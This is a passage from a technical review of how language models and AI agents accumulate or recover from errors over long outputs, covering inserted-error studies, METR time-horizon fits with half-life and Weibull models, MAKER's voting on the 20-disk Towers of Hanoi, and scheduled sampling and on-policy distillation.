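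Yerram and colleagues attribute C-MTP's errors on long solutions partly to the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and inference. This mismatch is real, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the written chain is also trained by teacher forcing, on more steps, and has the highest accuracy in every row of the first table. Unlike the written chain, C-MTP predicts several tokens at once, without letting one depend on another, and then discards their order by averaging. Both changes raise the per-step error, even on correct inputs.

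Training on its own outputs did not make CODI more robust than C-MTP to new kinds of problem either. Yerram and colleagues sorted problems by the pattern of their equations and tested both methods on patterns left out of training. The methods scored similarly on two-step problems, but C-MTP, with groups of four, scored 42.9% to CODI's 27.1% on three-step problems and 24.0% to 13.8% on four-step problems. C-MTP also trained about twice as fast because it uses teacher forcing.

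## Whether language models recover from errors in their own text

In the parity model, a wrong sign passes through every later step because nothing in the chain contradicts it. A language model usually has the question and all its earlier steps in its context, so it could notice a mistake and correct it. The repair rate in the two-state chain described earlier represents how often this happens. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2019, partly because they measured different things.

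### Damaged prefixes and growing error

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a model writes worse after its own text than after real text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles by teacher forcing, then gave it the first 20 words of an unseen article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more words. If drift builds up, the model should write better after real text, and the gap should grow with the length of the prefix.

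The margin was tiny and did not grow. The ratio between the two conditions' scores on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real articles, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Human raters scored the text written after real prefixes 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on a 0-to-5 quality scale. He et al. also compared next-word probabilities. To know the true probabilities, they sampled text from a large model and trained a smaller one on it. The smaller model's probabilities were only 1% to 3% further from the large model's when it continued its own text than when it continued the large model's.

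He and colleagues then damaged the prefix on purpose. Shuffling its words raised that distance by almost 90%, so the measure does respond to bad input. But the effect faded as the model kept writing, which they call self-recovery.

The model recovered its fluency, but this doesn't show that it can correct a mistake. After a prefix of random words, it wrote that a party official had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The next-word comparison also uses the source model as its standard, so a small model gets a perfect score if it continues a false statement exactly as its source would.

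In 2022 Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. They added up the gaps between the two models' next-token probabilities along the rollout and divided the total by the average gap on real text. Without drift, the result would equal the number of tokens, but it grew faster, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic.

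The excess over the no-drift total depended on the decoding rule, as did the amount of repetition:

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain random sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with more randomness | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

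The decoding rule does not change the model's error on real text, so Arora and colleagues attribute these differences to the contexts that each rule produces. They also found that perplexity, the standard score for language models, correlated almost perfectly with the error on real text (0.9997 on a log scale) but poorly with the error in rollouts (0.40).

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. An excess of 61% means that a 500-token text has a total error of about 800 in these units, compared with 500 without drift and 250,000 in the worst case. The growth has a quadratic part, but a small one. Length explains some of the remaining conflict, because He and colleagues, who found 1% to 3%, measured only up to about 100 words. If the 39% for plain sampling builds up in proportion to length, it averages about 5% over the first 60 tokens and is roughly twice that at the sixtieth.

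The choice of expert may also affect the results. In the next-word test by He and colleagues, the small model had been trained on the same source used to judge it. Arora and colleagues tuned their expert to Wikipedia, but GPT-2 had been trained on general web pages, so text that drifts into ordinary web prose counts as a growing error even if it contains no mistake.

### Errors inserted into reasoning chains

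Reasoning chains allow a stricter test, because the final answer is right or wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8, but in the altered step she buys 7 and has 12. The model may continue as if the total were 8 (silent bypass), note that the problem gives 3 and redo the sum (self-correction), or continue with 12 and give a wrong answer (error propagation).

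Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Another language model sorted the 21,238 continuations, with these results in percent:

| Position of the error | Bypassed | Self-corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (25% of the chain) | 37.2 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
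| Middle (50%) | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| Late (75%) | 53.9 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

Early errors propagated most often, but they also tend to have more steps after them, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Errors propagated 19.7% of the time with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. A constant repair rate would produce the opposite pattern, because more remaining steps would give the model more chances to repair the error. Long chains probably belong to harder problems, and an early error can affect more later steps. By the last quarter of the chain, the earlier correct steps may already have determined the answer. Among errors with three or four steps left, those in the middle of the chain propagated less often than both early and late ones, so position has no simple effect of its own.

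Difficulty mattered much more. The next table gives the percentage of errors that propagated, with each model's ordinary accuracy on the dataset in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

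Error type confounds the comparison between datasets, because the GSM8K errors were altered numbers and operations while the others were false claims in words. Jia and Mu therefore tested Gemma on the missing combinations of dataset and error type. False claims propagated only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, but altered numbers propagated 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Across 29 MMLU subjects, with the same question format and the same kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The size of the numerical change had little effect.

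Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by a regression, and the type of error for 0.8%, but "type" only distinguished errors in numbers from errors in words. Within MMLU, the kind of false claim did matter. Confident assertions of the wrong answer propagated 31.0% of the time, while denials of a factual premise propagated 8.5%.

The labels also separate bypass from self-correction much less reliably than they separate propagation from the other two outcomes. The share of non-propagated cases labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the sorting instructions. Two human annotators agreed with the published labels on whether the error propagated in 96% of 500 cases, but on the full three-way label in only 76%, mostly because they chose bypass for cases the sorting model had labeled self-correction. Gemma therefore probably corrected itself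 less often than the table suggests. The published propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard is also too high, because the scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, the rate was 24% by the annotators' labels and 44% by the published ones.

### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the lowest propagation rates on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, despite low accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training, which originates in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for correct answers. But they kept only responses in which the model wrote at least four steps after its long private reasoning, and they changed one of those steps, so the private reasoning may already have contained the right answer.

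In a larger study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's own correct chain of thought at one of five points and inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then wrote eight continuations and passed if at least five reached the right answer. Most models passed on nearly every problem, and the two strongest passed on more than 99% of problems even after five wrong steps in a row.

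These high rates depend on the choice of problems. The researchers kept only problems that every model, including the smallest, had already solved, so the questions were easy for the larger models. Jia and Mu's results suggest that recovery would be rarer on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Swapping models halfway through a chain showed that recovery depends on the model that continues it. QwQ-32B had a 97% pass rate when it continued disturbed chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had a 67% pass rate when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely above its 65% on its own chains.

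Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". Such expressions normally appear in about 15% of sentences. They became much more frequent after a disturbance, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite the chain in a more assertive style without changing its content, expressions of doubt fell by half and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance. Recovery also lengthened the chain. A wrong step made it 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and almost five times as long for the ninth.

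Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised the pass rate on logic problems by less than one percentage point, although it helped by 20 points when the disturbance was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted near the beginning. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) also found that RL training can improve recovery without phrases that announce a correction. Its experiment changed one digit in the last step of 193 partial solutions. Before RL, the model still reached the right answer 8.8% of the time. Steering its activations in a direction that lengthens answers raised this to 17.9% at best, and stronger steering lowered it to 7.3%. After RL, recovery rose sharply.

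### Right and wrong chains resumed midway

Researchers can also study recovery in chains left as the model wrote them, where any errors are the model's own. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (May 2026) cut chains off after 75% of their tokens, let the model write a new ending and checked whether it reached the same answer. They call this measure prefix consistency.

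The study tested five reasoning models on four sets of science and mathematics competition problems. In all 20 combinations of model and problem set, right answers came back more often than wrong ones. The table gives the percentages for the largest model and for the one with the narrowest gap on the science problems.

| Problems | GPT-OSS-120B, right | GPT-OSS-120B, wrong | Nemotron2-9B, right | Nemotron2-9B, wrong |
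|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| HMMT 2026 | 87.8 | 48.1 | 79.3 | 49.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 69.5 | 43.2 |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 54.7 |

Wrong chains are therefore less stable than right ones, so Iwase and colleagues give more weight to stable answers when they take a vote among a model's several attempts. On the median test, this weighted vote matched the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

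When a wrong answer changes, the new answer may also be wrong. The old ending and the new one are both random continuations of the same text, so changes from right to wrong should be about as common as changes from wrong to right. The balance is only approximate because the position of the cut depends on the length of the original. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and right chains reproduce their answer 66% of the time while wrong chains do so 22% of the time. Then about 11% of the wrong chains become right, and 67% reach a different wrong answer.

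On hard problems, much of the gap between right and wrong chains must come from this scatter among wrong answers, since a problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. The method also cannot distinguish a repair from a lucky new path, or from a case where the original mistake came after the cut and there was nothing to repair. It does show that some wrong chains can still reach a right answer when continued afresh from three-quarters of the way through. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that new continuations from the same intermediate point of a failed solution sometimes succeed.

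### Errors that models make themselves

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) measures natural errors most directly. It compares "thinking" models, trained to write long chains, with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, checked each response for seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error. The recovery rate is the share of flawed responses that still end in the right answer.

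On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the thinking models recovered 40.8% of the time and the ordinary models 17.8%. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the rates were 16.8% and 6.3%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for the thinking models. The ordinary models took more shortcuts on that test, and the shortcuts often worked.

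These rates overstate repair. One of the seven failure types is a "lucky guess", a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery even though the model fixed nothing. The labels also cover the whole response and do not record whether a correction followed the mistake. Flawed responses with an explicit self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without one, which is better evidence of repair. This is still a correlation, and models may correct themselves more easily on problems they understand.

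RL may not be the only source of self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open model, after supervised training and before any RL. The version trained on long reasoning chains corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the other version did so in 1.0%.

Studies that examine only wrong answers cannot estimate how often models repair their errors, because a repaired chain usually ends in a right answer and is therefore excluded. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors typically carried through to the end after an RL run, but the researchers inspected only wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found that most failures begin early, but they called a segment invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer, which excludes repaired errors by definition.

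### What an inserted error can show

When researchers insert an error into a model's text, they control its position and content, so they can give many models the same mistake and attribute any change in the answer to it. Inserted errors also resemble some real situations, such as a wrong result from a search tool. However, this method cannot measure how often a model makes mistakes, and it may be misleading about how the model handles its own mistakes.

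Two differences make recovery from inserted errors look easier than recovery from natural ones. First, Jia and Mu, like von Recum and colleagues, inserted errors only into chains that had led to right answers, so the model had already shown that it could do the step correctly. When a model makes an error by itself, it may lack the knowledge needed to see the problem. Second, an inserted error may stand out because the model would have given it a low probability, whereas its own errors usually had a higher probability. However, some inserted claims are more assertive than anything the model would write, which biases the comparison the other way.

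*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own output or in external input, and found that models corrected it far less often when it was in their own output. The gap, which the researchers call the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), that figure covers 14 open models without reasoning training.

The researchers also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Because these errors were chosen for having gone uncorrected, the correction rate in the model's own output was zero, so the researchers showed them to the models as external input instead. The models then caught errors they had missed in their own text, so lack of knowledge was not always the cause. Adding a word such as "Wait" after the error also prompted corrections. Von Recum and colleagues found that such words had a small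 effect, perhaps because their models already expressed doubt without prompting.

A model's internal activations may contain information about errors that its stated confidence barely reflects. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' activations to predict whether a chain would end in a right answer. Given one right and one wrong chain, it scored the right one higher 95% of the time. The models rated their own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones. At the first reasoning step, the classifier already scored the right chain higher 79% of the time, so part of the signal may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a detected error. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors.

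*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also concludes that the main difficulty for models without reasoning training is noticing errors as they write. The researchers ran 27,568 continuations on four families of open models and found that inserting statements of low confidence steered the models away from wrong paths. But even when the researchers showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so noticing cannot be the only difficulty.

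## Success rates on very long tasks

Inserting an error into a chain shows whether a model can repair it, but doesn't measure how often a model completes tasks that take many hours. The best-known measurements of this success rate come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks of widely varying length.

### Task length in human time

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from test runs. An AI agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits the curve

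$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as $t$ grows, and $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This horizon is measured in human time, so it differs from both the number of steps $H$ and the time the agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

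| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first paper, in March 2025, put the doubling time at seven months.

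The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimates for individual models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there are few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only five of them take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

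The November update added longer tasks and some that no program can score. The human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. Results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A software agent can often run its code, see that it fails and try to repair the mistake, but an agent choosing a research direction has no such signal.

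### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of why success falls with length. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025), the hazard rate is constant, so that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that the task contains. This is the formula $(1-e)^n$ again, with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

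$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. Each additional hour then halves its chance of success, so it succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it reliably. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length almost four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 3.6 months, the gap is just under two years.

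For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon rather than the third that an exponential curve would give. METR reads that figure off a fitted curve whose shape fixes the ratio, so it is not a direct measurement. Ord fitted exponential curves to the underlying success rates of six agents and judged the fit about as good as METR's overall, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

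Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their measured rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord noted that this might be because people correct mistakes better, or only because the data pooled people with different abilities.

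### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It adds a shape parameter, $k$:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

The hazard rate is then proportional to $t^{\,k-1}$. If $k=1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a part that wears out. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls, and at $k=0.6$ each doubling of the time lowers it by 24%.

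Hamilton estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every model. Within two weeks, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. Ord puts $k$ at 0.37 for people and typically about 0.6 for AI agents, though the fits for some leading models are closer to 0.9. Newer models have a lower hazard rate at every length, but their $k$ has hardly changed.

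An agent with a one-hour horizon and $k=0.6$ succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, which is better than the half-life model predicts. It does worse than predicted on short tasks, with a success rate of 84% instead of 93% at six minutes and a 99% horizon of three seconds instead of 52.

The three-second figure is not a reliable estimate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, so we remain very uncertain about how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. Much useful work requires that level of reliability.

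### Recovery or uneven difficulty

METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, but not when a failed attempt went wrong. The hazard rate "as a task goes on" is therefore inferred by comparing success rates on short and long tasks. A falling hazard rate doesn't by itself show that an agent that has survived the first hour has learned to catch its own mistakes.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any recovery, just as a mixture of easy and hard questions can flatten the success curve for tokens. Suppose the agent's half-life is 24 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within each group. Average success is then 49% at one hour, 33% at two and 20% at four, almost exactly the Weibull figures for $k=0.6$.

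METR's results for GPT-5 are direct evidence that difficulty is uneven. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If length alone determined its chances, its success rate on these tasks would lie between 40% and 63%, and six attempts at the same task would all have the same outcome on fewer than 7% of tasks. Recovery may still play a part, but something other than length clearly affects whether GPT-5 succeeds.

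Errors in the human times would also lower $k$. If some "two-hour" tasks really take one hour and others four, the measured curve is flatter than the true one.

### Length as difficulty

Jacob Hilton goes further and treats length itself as a sign of difficulty. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, assumes that only the hardest one matters. Let the task draw $n_T$ random numbers and the agent $n_M$ from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. The largest of all the numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so

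$$P(\text{success})=\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths. If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, the formula becomes $1/(1+t/T_{50})$, which is METR's curve with $\beta=1$. Hilton checked this against METR's fits for 14 AI models and found values of $\beta$ between 0.71 and 1.13, mostly a little below 1, as expected if the human times are noisy. For people, $\beta$ was 0.56.

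Doubling the task length lowers the success rate less here than under a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks instead of a quarter, because the same draw applies to both halves, and an agent that completes the first half probably had a good draw. The table compares the four accounts for a horizon of about one hour, with success rates in percent.

| Account of failure | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
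|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 93 | 50 | 25 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 84 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 9 |
| Two kinds of task, constant hazard in each | 91 | 49 | 33 | 20 | 8 |
| Hardest subtask decides | 91 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 11 |

The last three rows would be very hard to tell apart with a few dozen long tasks. A better test would record where failed attempts went wrong, on long and short tasks of matched difficulty.

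Hilton pointed out that agents can recover from small errors, which the half-life model leaves out, and that they can fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. Ord replied that a more natural model would be a gauntlet, where the agent has to pass every subtask but the chance of passing varies from one to the next. A constant hazard rate is the special case in which all the chances are equal.

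*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that each minute of human time carries the same risk of failure. It fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks from the same suite and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

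### A million moves without an error

Repeating the same small step many times is one way to separate length from difficulty. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves. When researchers asked leading models to write out the full list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed completely with more.

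*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The inputs therefore look the same late in the task as they do early on, and a long context cannot build up and confuse the model.

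For each move, MAKER samples answers to the same question until one has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples a new one instead of trying to repair it. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. They chose it after measuring several models' per-step error rates on a random sample of moves, with correct inputs. The error rate did not noticeably change with the number of disks. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but its expected cost for the whole puzzle was much higher. Reasoning models with even higher prices per token would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they had made no mistakes.

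### How voting reduces the error

Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$, that all the wrong votes agree on one answer, and that the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $k+j$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{k+j}(1-p)^{j}$. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by $k$, and its probability is $p^{j}(1-p)^{k+j}$. The first is larger than the second by a factor of

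$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k},$$

whatever $j$ is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, so this factor is also the odds that the right answer wins the vote. A run of $s$ steps is therefore perfect with probability

$$P(\text{perfect run})=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s},$$

which is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive from the gambler's ruin problem for one move per call.

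With 99% accuracy per vote, the ratio $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99, so each extra vote of margin makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The table gives the formula's results for the 1,048,575 moves. The half-life is the number of moves over which the chance of a perfect run halves.

| Margin $k$ | Average votes per move | Chance that a move is wrong | Half-life in moves | Chance of a perfect run |
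|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 69 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 670,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% |

The chance of a perfect run still falls exponentially with length, but the half-life grows so fast with each added vote that a fourth is enough. The margin needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Without voting, the model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95% chance of a perfect run.

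The actual run used $k=3$. By the formula, this gives a 95% chance of success if a vote is wrong less than 0.36% of the time, and a 99.9% chance if one vote in 1,000 is wrong. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially with each further round, although one move took 18 rounds.

### What the method needs

The million moves required little insight because Meyerson and colleagues put the complete strategy in the prompt and knew in advance what counted as one step. They did this to test whether a model can carry out a plan, and they leave finding a good decomposition as an open question.

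Each step must also be short and self-contained. The position of 20 disks fits in a prompt, and nothing else about the past matters. If a call had to produce many moves at once, two correct responses would have to match on all of them, and responses with an error would rarely agree with any other response. In the paper's formula, the cost grows as $p^{-m}$ with the number of moves $m$ per call. With 99% accuracy per move, this factor is about 2.7 times as large for blocks of 100 moves as for single moves, and about 23,000 times as large for blocks of 1,000.

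Voting also depends on errors being independent, and the experiment suggests they were not always. In a test on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But over the whole puzzle, when MAKER accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two that independence predicts. Discarding those responses removed part of the excess.

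Correlated errors matter because voting favors whichever answer is more likely. Suppose that on one move, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer would win the vote 23% of the time with a margin of $k=3$ and 16% with $k=4$, and larger margins would lower the rate further. The entire run could succeed no more often than that one move, because each later call treats the position it receives as correct and would not fix the mistake.

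These conditions are very different from those of METR's long tasks. METR describes the typical one as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Nobody can list the steps beforehand, and a later step may depend on everything the agent has already tried. Votes would also be hard to count, because MAKER needs two answers to match exactly. That is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct repairs to a program may share almost no code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though that model would also make errors.

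## Training a model on its own earlier outputs

MAKER prevents drift by giving every call a short, familiar input. Most tasks don't allow that, so the model has to continue its own text, which teacher forcing doesn't train it to do. One group of training methods therefore takes some or all of the training inputs from the model's own rollouts, as DAgger does in driving. These methods need a target for the next token after a prefix that no person wrote, and most of the difficulties come from choosing that target.

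### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues mixed correct and self-generated inputs one token at a time. Before each prediction, their algorithm flips a biased coin. With probability $\epsilon$ the model receives the correct previous token, and otherwise it receives its own guess at that token. The guesses of an untrained model are close to random, so $\epsilon$ starts near 1 and falls during training. One of their schedules sets its value at update $i$ to

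$$\epsilon_i=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}}.$$

With $k=1{,}000$, the chance of a correct input falls to 50% after about 6,900 updates and to 9% after 9,200.

An entry using the method won the 2015 MSCOCO image captioning contest. On the development images, the method raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Training only on the model's own tokens lowered the score to 49.7. Replacing the model's guesses with random words gave 90.9, so about half of the gain may come simply from disturbing the input.

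The weakness of scheduled sampling is that the target is always the next word of the reference text, even when the model's input differs from that text. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model guesses "walk" for the fourth word. The input is then "I took a walk", and training teaches the model to write "walk" again.

This matters less when an outside signal determines the right output at each position, as in the handwriting task described earlier. In the speech experiments by Bengio and colleagues, each target labeled a particular slice of sound, so it was correct whatever the model had predicted before. They also mention an earlier sentence-parsing method that used a "dynamic oracle", which adapts the target to the decisions already made. For free text, the oracle would have to continue any draft sensibly, which large language models can now roughly do.

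### The student writes and the teacher scores

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger or more skilled. In off-policy distillation the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so this is teacher forcing with a model as the author. On-policy distillation uses the student's text instead:

1. The student writes a complete answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same prefix.
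3. The update raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did, and lowers the others.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For a student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

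where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the student's own text before token $t$. In practice, as Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H}A_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and treats $A_t$ as a constant. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, $A_t$ is 0.47 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, $A_t$ is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. The update also treats the prefix as fixed, so a token gets no blame for the trouble it causes later.

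The first formula is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Off-policy training with log loss minimizes the forward divergence described earlier, which averages over the teacher's text instead. An example with three possible answers, where A and B are good and C is bad, shows how much the direction matters.

| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
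|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

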